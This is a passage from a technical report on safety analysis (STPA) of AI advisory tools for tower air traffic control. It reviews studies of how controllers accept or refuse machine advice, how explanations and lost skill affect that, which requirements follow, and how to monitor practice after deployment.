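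### Refusing good advice

Westin designed this experiment to test whether air traffic controllers would reject a machine's advice even if it matched their own way of working. Controllers from Shannon Area Control Centre in Ireland first resolved conflicts by hand in short simulated scenarios. The researchers then spent two weeks turning the recorded solutions into "automated" advice. In the last week, the controllers saw the same conflicts again, with the map rotated and the waypoints renamed. Half the advice repeated a controller's own earlier solution, and half repeated a colleague's different but workable one. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice.

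The participants accepted 56.6 per cent of their colleagues' solutions and 75.0 per cent of their own, refusing 64 of the 256 they had chosen themselves a few weeks before. None reported recognising their own solutions.

Westin considered several explanations and tested some of them. In a smaller experiment, he told five experienced air traffic controllers that advice came either from a colleague or from a machine. The controllers favoured the human adviser in questionnaires, but not in their decisions in the simulator. They also sometimes accepted advice they disagreed with. The result does not support a bias against machines, but five people are too few to rule one out.

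Inconsistency explains more rejections of advice. Westin compared how the participants in his experiments had resolved repeated conflicts by hand. They were consistent about broad choices, such as whether to turn one aircraft behind another, but much less consistent about details such as the direction and size of the turn. Someone may therefore reject a solution they used a month ago because another seems slightly better today.

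This only partly helps to interpret P2. Westin's participants could reject the advice and resolve the conflict another way, so a refusal was usually harmless. "Hold the departure" leaves the controller fewer safe alternatives. If A is about to go around, rejecting the message and clearing B leads to the hazard unless the controller also keeps the two aircraft apart.

The analyst must also allow for reasonable refusals. The air traffic controllers in the SafeOPS workshops expected to withhold the clearance after most warnings. But in good visibility, with two aircraft in the same wake-turbulence category, they might clear B and watch A closely, because they could keep the aircraft apart by eye. Humm and Abate note that this applies especially when the predicted chance of a go-around is low. A refusal is unwarranted if what the air traffic controller knew at the time gave good reason to hold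 B and no adequate reason to clear it. Judging the refusal by what A did next would be unfair, because even a well-founded refusal will sometimes turn out badly.

Past false alarms are another likely cause of refusal. Humm and Abate describe versions of the existing short-term conflict alert that extend each flight path in a straight line and ignore planned changes, so they can sound an alarm about an aircraft that is about to level off safely below another. People who have learned to discount one alert may well discount the next. In the invented example, where ten of the 12 warnings are false, an air traffic controller would have good reason to doubt every warning, including the two correct ones. Some workshop participants wanted to be able to switch off the go-around alert if its predictions were poor.

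An earlier European project, HARVIS, came closer to the go-around case by simulating a cockpit tool that suggested going around, but it tested pilots. According to Humm and Abate, the participants were interested in such support but had little trust in AI, and the project proposed training and a review of the AI's reasons after each flight. Pilots decide about their own landing, so this result may not apply to an air traffic controller deciding about a departure.

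### Delay and loss of skill

An air traffic controller may accept good advice but act on it too late. Thomas applies the four types of unsafe control action to changes in belief as well as to feedback, which prompts the analyst to look for beliefs that change too late. In P2, the air traffic controller may have begun to speak B's clearance before reading the message. Their belief that A will land then changes a few seconds too late, although the advice was good and they made no error of judgement.

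In Westin's main experiment, participants took 4.7 seconds on average to accept advice and 6.9 seconds to reject it. They also responded about a second faster to their own solutions than to a colleague's. The simulation ran at four times normal speed, so these times do not show how long a tower controller would need. They do suggest that rejecting advice takes longer than accepting it, which matters if the controller has only seconds before B starts to roll.

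People may also overlook the message. Humm and Abate cite research showing that the existing conflict alert, a small blinking red label, can go unnoticed, especially under high workload. A change of marker colour could be missed too. Making it more noticeable could also make it more distracting, and some workshop participants already thought that the colour change might distract them from other arrivals.

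Loss of skill develops over months, and an analyst can easily confuse it with over-reliance because in both cases an air traffic controller who has the tool checks A less carefully. Switching the tool off reveals the difference. A controller who merely relied on it goes back to checking A competently, whereas one who has lost skill also goes back to checking but interprets the signs less well than before.

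*Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish workshop with a handful of air traffic control experts, two of whom tried a digital assistant in a simulator. The participants feared losing skill if the assistant resolved most conflicts and handed back only some difficult ones. The workshop recorded this fear as opinion and did not measure the effect. The assistant is also not advisory-only, because it takes a default action if the air traffic controller does not respond in time. The 2026 tests by Carvell and colleagues have little bearing on how people respond to advice, because they too concern software that controls simulated traffic itself.

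The go-around tool poses a smaller risk to air traffic controllers' skills than the Swedish assistant does. At Airport 2, controllers would still get no warning of 27 or 28 go-arounds in every 35, so they would keep practising how to respond to them. They might get less practice at judging from A's speed and height whether the approach is going wrong.

### What explanations and confidence displays change

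Designers often propose adding explanations so that controllers refuse less advice. MAHALO, a European project that began in 2020, tested this idea on advice for resolving en-route conflicts. Before the experiments, Nunes, Borst and colleagues (2021) predicted in *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control* that air traffic controllers would accept more advice if the display explained more and if the advice matched their own preferences.

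Westin, Borst and colleagues then tested both predictions in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, with 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden, and analysed the data from 32. Each participant first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Some weeks later, they supervised a program that managed routine traffic and proposed a new heading for one aircraft in each of 18 runs. The advice followed the participant's own habits, followed those of the group, or was optimised without regard to anyone's habits. The display showed the proposed heading alone, the heading with a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, or both of these with a text explanation that included the separation the advice aimed for.

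More explanation had no significant overall effect, though the trend was towards less acceptance. In one Italian scenario, participants given more explanation agreed more with the group's advice but less with the personal and optimised advice. Westin and colleagues suggest that stating the intended separation made it easier for participants to compare it with their own preferred margin. With the fullest explanation in that scenario, participants whose usual margin was close to the one in the optimised advice typically left that advice unchanged. Those with a different margin altered the resulting separation by a median of 2.57 nautical miles.

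In Westin's 2017 thesis, nine trainees understood a more informative conflict diagram better than a simpler one, but it did not change how much they favoured their own solutions over a colleague's. In both projects, understanding and acceptance were separate effects. Westin and colleagues conclude that explanations should help people judge whether advice suits the situation, even if they then accept less of it.

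The findings on personal preferences conflict. Westin's original experiment showed a clear advantage for a participant's own solutions. In MAHALO, Swedish participants agreed more with personal advice than with the optimised advice in one scenario, and more than with the group's advice in the other. In an Italian scenario, participants preferred the optimised advice to both. Westin and colleagues point out that they had too little data to train a personal model for each participant, so they built the models from patterns in only six solutions per conflict. The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Italy it came early and aimed for a separation of about seven nautical miles, while in Sweden it came later and aimed for more than ten. The participants may have been reacting to these differences in the advice. The paper concludes that personalisation makes advice more acceptable,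 which the Swedish results support better than the Italian ones.

The evidence on confidence displays consists of opinions. Humm and Abate interviewed nine air traffic controllers, who did not want to follow a changing percentage during an approach. They said their response to a prediction would depend on whether it was "an accurate 80% probability or an inaccurate 100% probability", that is, on whether the tool was well calibrated. They also expected to withhold a clearance in most conditions even if the chance of a go-around was 50 per cent or less. A percentage might therefore change their decision mainly in good weather, when they could keep the aircraft apart by eye.

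The experts in Lundberg and colleagues' workshop wanted to know which factors the assistant would consider and how it would react if another aircraft changed its route. Instead, it displayed details of a conflict that they already knew. They trusted it to check a route for restricted areas, but not for conflicts. For the go-around tool, this suggests teaching air traffic controllers which causes of go-arounds the classifier can detect and which responses the rule behind "hold the departure" takes into account.

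An explanation would help with both T2 and P2 only if it made people refuse bad advice more often and good advice less often, and none of these experiments shows whether it would. A higher acceptance rate could mean both that P2 had become less likely and that T2 had become more dangerous. A tower simulation would need to include false warnings as well as correct ones, and count the refusals of each separately, to show whether a reason such as "too fast" beside the marker improved controllers' decisions.

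## Setting requirements and checking that the model still holds

Each identified cause of an unsafe advisory needs a requirement, a party able to meet it, and a test. Row T2 is a good example because no single party can deal with all its causes. In that row, the tool shows "hold the departure" when aircraft B is lined up on the runway and aircraft A is continuing to land.

### From one unsafe advisory to five requirements

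Inverting T2 gives a constraint that no classifier can always meet, because nobody knows for certain what A will do. The developer could promise a limited error rate instead, but go-arounds are so rare that testing this would take a long time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 90 per cent of warnings are right, the developer needs 29 warnings with none false, or 46 with one false. The SafeOPS model gave about eight warnings in 10,000 approaches at Airport 2, so these tests would take roughly 36,000 and 57,000 approaches. The developer would also have to run the tool with its display off, because an air traffic controller who sees a false warning may send A around, which would make the warning look right.

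T2 is dangerous because the message leaves out the instruction to A, so a better requirement would be to include it. An air traffic controller who followed a false warning would then make A abandon its landing, but A would not land on an occupied runway. The table below starts from this change. Its numbers are invented, and a real tower would set its own.

| Who must meet it | Requirement | Test |
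|---|---|---|
| Tool developer | When a departure has lined up, the tool must never advise holding it without also advising a go-around instruction to the next arrival. | Run the rule on every combination of prediction and flight-strip status. |
| Display designer | Both pieces of advice must appear and disappear together. After a two-second look, an air traffic controller must be able to name both actions. | Check screen recordings, then run a reading trial with air traffic controllers who have not seen the message before. |
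| Authors of the air traffic controllers' procedures | If a departure is on the runway without take-off clearance when the next arrival is two nautical miles out, the air traffic controller must tell the arrival to go around. | Compare radar and radio recordings. |
| Training staff | Before using the tool, each air traffic controller must keep to the two-mile limit in ten simulator runs, half of them with false advice. | Check the simulator logs. |
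| Service provider's management | A named manager must investigate every breach of the limit within seven days and have the power to switch off the recommendation. | Audit the investigations, and have the manager switch it off in a drill. |

The two-mile limit comes from the timings in Beller and colleagues' simulation. Two miles out at 140 knots, A is about 51 seconds from the runway, and B took nearly 48 seconds to lift off after its clearance, so a later clearance would leave almost no margin. The limit does not depend on the tool, so it still protects B when the flight strip is out of date and the tool shows the wrong message.

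Some of these requirements are stronger than others. Harkleroad and colleagues reproduce a ranking from a US military standard that puts eliminating a hazard by design first, warning devices fourth, and procedures and training last. For the most serious hazards, the standard advises against relying on procedures and training alone. More training therefore does not make up for a developer's refusal to change the message.

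The new message, "Send the arrival around", is a second recommendation, so the analyst also has to ask when it would be unsafe, for instance when another aircraft is crossing the missed approach path.

### Why "shall verify the advice" is weak

If a team replaces the whole table with the single requirement "The air traffic controller shall verify the advice", it assigns the controller a duty without providing the means to carry it out.

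First, the air traffic controller lacks time. Even a message at four miles leaves only about 35 seconds before B's usual clearance, and the controller has other traffic to handle then.

The air traffic controller also needs information from sources that the tool does not use, and the radar screen may not be one of them. Looking out of the window is independent of the tool but depends on the weather. Asking the crew is also independent, but it interrupts them at a busy moment, and they cannot answer if they have not yet decided.

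Finally, the air traffic controller must be free to refuse the tool's advice. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) examines the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), a prototype for Alicante airport in Spain that suggests to tower controllers the order in which aircraft should use the runway. The paper lists among ISA's weaknesses that controllers may rely on it too much while remaining responsible, and may be liable after an incident that follows bad advice. A duty to verify the advice would, on its own, add to this problem, because after an accident it is easy to say that the controller should have checked.

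The analyst can turn the sentence into requirements for the people who control these conditions. The developer must make the advice appear at least 30 seconds before B's usual clearance. The equipment supplier must show A's position from a source that the classifier does not use, such as multilateration. Management must state in the operations manual that an air traffic controller may refuse advice without giving a reason at the time. After that, the analyst can reasonably ask the air traffic controller to compare A's speed and height with the second source before acting.

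### What reviewers found about this step

The five requirements in the table came from knowing how towers and displays work, not from any rule of STPA. Harkleroad and colleagues criticised this part of the method in 2013. Reviewing the interval-management study for MIT Lincoln Laboratory, they judged the early steps systematic enough for trained analysts to repeat, but found no structured way to get from scenarios to requirements. One requirement set a particular accuracy for aircraft position broadcasts, and they could not tell where the figures came from or whether the concept needed them. The analysis also missed some scenarios, such as speed advice hiding other information on the screen.

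The study was on track to produce several hundred requirements, because each of its nine high-level constraints expanded into 30 to 60 specific ones. Many were duplicates. For example, advice that creates a conflict and advice given to the wrong aircraft both led to requirements for algorithm checks or training. Harkleroad and colleagues note that STPA has no direct way to find duplicates or contradictions, because the analyst derives requirements for each scenario separately.

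The go-around tables would have the same problem. Rows T2 and T5 can both lead to P3 and P6, so a team working row by row could write the two-mile limit four times. Contradictions are more serious. T1, the missed go-around, is a reason to lower the warning threshold, but T2 is a reason to raise it. A register that lists each requirement once, with its owner, its test and all the rows it serves, would expose most duplicates, but somebody would still have to choose the threshold and record the reason. The two-part message makes that choice easier because it makes false warnings less dangerous.

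Some of these criticisms of STPA have fair answers. Harkleroad and colleagues say that other methods share many of the same problems. A duplicate is also less serious than a gap. The interval-management study had limited resources, and its analysts had only occasional access to air traffic specialists. Thomas's 2024 procedure orders the search for solutions, but the solutions still depend on what the team knows.

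*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), is the fullest reply. Specialists from the FAA, EASA, Brazil's aviation authority, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through standard assessments. They then compared both sets of results with problems found in service, which neither the STPA teams nor the earlier assessors had known about. The participants found real flaws that the standard assessments had missed. Most believed STPA would have caught the Boeing 737 MAX's automation and human factors problems more reliably than current practice.

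This is useful evidence, but it comes from interested parties. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, and Van Houdt co-sponsored the project. The comparison used systems whose flaws had already escaped the standard methods, so those methods could hardly have done better than STPA. The conclusions are survey answers from about 20 FAA specialists and their colleagues elsewhere, and the agencies have not adopted them as official positions. They support the claim that STPA finds problems other methods overlook. None of the eleven main findings covers duplicates or deriving requirements, so the 2013 criticism of that step largely stands.

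Thomas and Van Houdt report that the FAA has no guidance for companies that want to submit an STPA and no specific criteria for staff who review one. They also insist that a team needs a facilitator, typically with years of experience leading large STPA projects. Participants pointed out that companies have little reason to show regulators the weaknesses a new method reveals, since this could delay approval.

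### How recent projects assessed AI advice

European projects that develop AI advice have mostly used other methods. One of these projects, SafeTeam, has a tool that predicts unstable approaches, a task closely related to predicting go-arounds. SafeTeam's *Bow-Tie Analysis and Alternative Risk Assessment Frameworks* (2025) examines the bowtie, a diagram with an undesired event in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and barriers on both sides. At a workshop with the UK Civil Aviation Authority in September 2024, 21 project members concluded that bowties do not suit higher levels of automation, partly because they can represent little of the interaction between people and machines.

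SafeTeam lists STPA as an alternative that could be used for air traffic control automation, but did not try it because the tools were not mature enough. The British regulator's specialists have not formally reviewed or endorsed the recommendations. According to the report, regulators typically let the developer choose the method and then judge whether it covers the critical safety problems. A developer who chooses STPA therefore has to show that it covers those problems.

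Stroeve and colleagues used eight methods on ISA and name STPA only as a possible addition. One of the eight, a hazard and operability study, is a structured brainstorm with guide words, and it took seven people one day. The simulation took eight people about 90 days. Most of the effort of testing the requirements in the table would therefore go into simulator work, so it would make sense to use the same sessions to test the display and train the first air traffic controllers.

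In *Safety Assessment 2030*, Meyer, Bjursten Carlsson and colleagues (2024) looked for hazards in what air traffic controllers expect of a tool. Most of the team work for LFV, the Swedish air navigation service provider. An assessor using their guideline picks a function of the tool, lists the information from it that people use in safety-critical decisions, and pairs each item with a way it could mislead, such as "too late" or "too similar". Pairing "hold the departure" with "too late" leads the assessor to consider a controller who expects any warning to arrive before B's usual clearance, and who clears B because none has. An STPA analyst could use such pairs in the fourth step to find false beliefs.

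Meyer and colleagues tried the guideline on an AI assistant that recommends solutions to en-route conflicts, in a workshop with two air traffic controllers. They thought it worked well, though identifying the relevant information was still difficult. The guideline worked less well on a remote tower whose equipment the participants had used for years. Meyer and colleagues suspect that people stop noticing what they expect of a familiar system. If so, a tower should record its controllers' expectations of a new tool before the tool enters service, while the controllers can still name them.

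### How practice changes while the design stays the same

A tool can still be documented as advisory-only after air traffic controllers have stopped treating it as advice. A default in ISA can contribute to this. When ISA proposes a new order, the flight strips blink for ten seconds, and the new order stays on the display if the air traffic controller does nothing. Stroeve and colleagues describe the air traffic controller as having full authority over the sequence. Yet in one of their scenarios, an air traffic controller is distracted while the order changes, then clears a departure because the strips now show it first, without having decided to accept the new order. By then the next arrival is so close that its crew has to go around.

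Habits can have the same effect even without a default. Meyer and colleagues describe how a tool that only adds information is optional at first, but people then become overconfident in it and let it shape the order of their work. In a tower, a controller could end up looking closely at an arrival only after its marker has turned red.

People outside the tower may also use an output for a purpose its designers never intended. After flight MH370 vanished from secondary radar in March 2014, Malaysia Airlines believed its flight tracker was still exchanging signals with the aircraft. Air traffic controllers in Kuala Lumpur passed the tracker's positions on to Ho Chi Minh City. According to Meyer and colleagues, the airline took more than two hours after the loss of contact to explain that the tracker was only projecting the flight's path. The tracker was not designed for safety-related tasks.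 A neighbouring sector that heard about go-around warnings by telephone could start to depend on them in a similar way.

Managers can change practice too, by fitting more departures between arrivals, which leaves air traffic controllers less time to question a message.

### What to measure

Four measures can help a tower notice such changes if it records a baseline before the tool goes live. ISA has not entered operation, so its trials provide no normal values from daily use for comparison.

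The *acceptance rate* is the share of recommendations that air traffic controllers follow. A rise from 80 to 98 per cent could come from better advice or from less checking. The rate is also hard to define, because a hold for wake turbulence looks like acceptance, and with ISA, failing to see the proposal does too.

Calculating the rate separately for correct and false advice would help, but live traffic provides too few cases. The SafeOPS records average about 170,000 approaches a year at each airport. With the accuracy measured at Airport 2, that many approaches would produce about 140 warnings a year. A dozen of them would be false, and a departure would be waiting in only some of those. Stroeve and colleagues suggest inserting wrong advice into simulations to see whether controllers detect it, which would supply the missing cases.

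A very short *time to accept* is more informative than a long one. If checking A's speed and looking at the runway takes at least three seconds, an air traffic controller who responds in one second did not make those checks after the message appeared, though they may have made them earlier if they had already noticed that A was too fast. A long time may only mean that the controller was busy with another aircraft. With the two-part message, the time can be measured from radio recordings because the instruction to A marks the moment of acceptance, but holding B leaves no such record.

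*Refusals later judged right* show whether air traffic controllers still use their own judgement, and they also provide some evidence about the tool. When a controller refuses to hold B, A usually carries on, so the records show what A's crew did. If the controller accepts the warning and sends A around, the records can't show what the crew would otherwise have done. Refusals are not a fair sample of the tool's advice, though, because controllers refuse when the approach looks normal. To judge refusals without hindsight, reviewers should watch the recording only up to the moment B is cleared. If there are no refusals, this measure cannot distinguish an excellent tool from a controller who no longer questions it.

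*Performance with the tool off* is the most direct test of whether the tower can still manage without it. Stroeve and colleagues recommend occasional regular work without ISA's advice, to keep skills from fading. This produces little data, however, because a controller who handles 100 arrivals a shift would see a go-around only about once in three shifts. To measure performance, the tower should use simulator runs and compare each controller with their own baseline. Controllers who know that the tool is off may pay more attention than usual, so a good result shows that they still have the skill, but not that they use it when the tool is on.

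Reports of surprise are an easy addition. Meyer and colleagues surveyed 48 Swedish en-route air traffic controllers about the last time their present system had surprised them. System malfunctions contributed to 42 per cent of the cases, and poor knowledge of the system and unclear displays to 23 per cent each. None of the cases had led to a loss of separation. A cluster of such reports after an update would be an early sign that people have misunderstood the new version. But a false expectation causes no surprise if nobody notices it, so a lack of reports doesn't show that people have understood the new version.

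### When to reopen the control structure

The analyst should return to the second step and redraw the diagram when the tool gains an output, a recipient or a connection to another system, or when somebody's authority changes. Examples include showing the warning to a neighbouring sector and requiring air traffic controllers to explain refusals. A new classifier version, a different threshold, a new speed rule for arrivals and smaller gaps between aircraft do not change the arrows, so the analyst can keep the diagram and revisit the tables and scenarios. Smaller gaps, for instance, alter the contexts in which advice is unsafe.

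The measures can also show that the diagram has become wrong even though nobody has changed the tool. If air traffic controllers in the simulator follow false advice as often as correct advice, or break the two-mile limit when the tool is off, their freedom to refuse advice is no longer a safeguard. The analyst should then redraw the diagram with the tool above the air traffic controller, because that is how the system now works, and management should treat this arrangement as a fault to correct. Management could switch off the recommendation and keep the red marker, or restore the old spacing until air traffic controllers have practised without the tool. Because habits change slowly, without a single event to prompt a review, the model should also be reviewed at regular intervals, such as once a year.

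A hazard analysis is easier to update if every entry keeps its label. Harkleroad and colleagues say that analysts can update STPA results without starting again, but they found the labels in the interval-management study confusing. One series ran from UCA1.S to UCA11.S with no UCA3.S.

### A reviewer's checklist

1. Does the diagram show everyone and everything that can receive the output, and what happens if nobody responds?
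2. Do the tool's rows cover missing advice, and advice that is correct but incomplete?
3. Does each requirement have one owner with the power to meet it, and a test that it could fail?
4. Which requirements rest on procedures or training alone, and why was no design change possible?
5. Where an air traffic controller must check advice, how many seconds are there, what independent information is available, and may they refuse?
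6. Has the team merged duplicate requirements and recorded how it settled contradictory ones?
7. Did the simulations include false advice, and did the tower record a baseline without the tool?
8. Who led the analysis, and did the team include people with experience of STPA, of the classifier and of working in a tower?
9. What would reopen the analysis, who watches for it, and who can switch the tool off?
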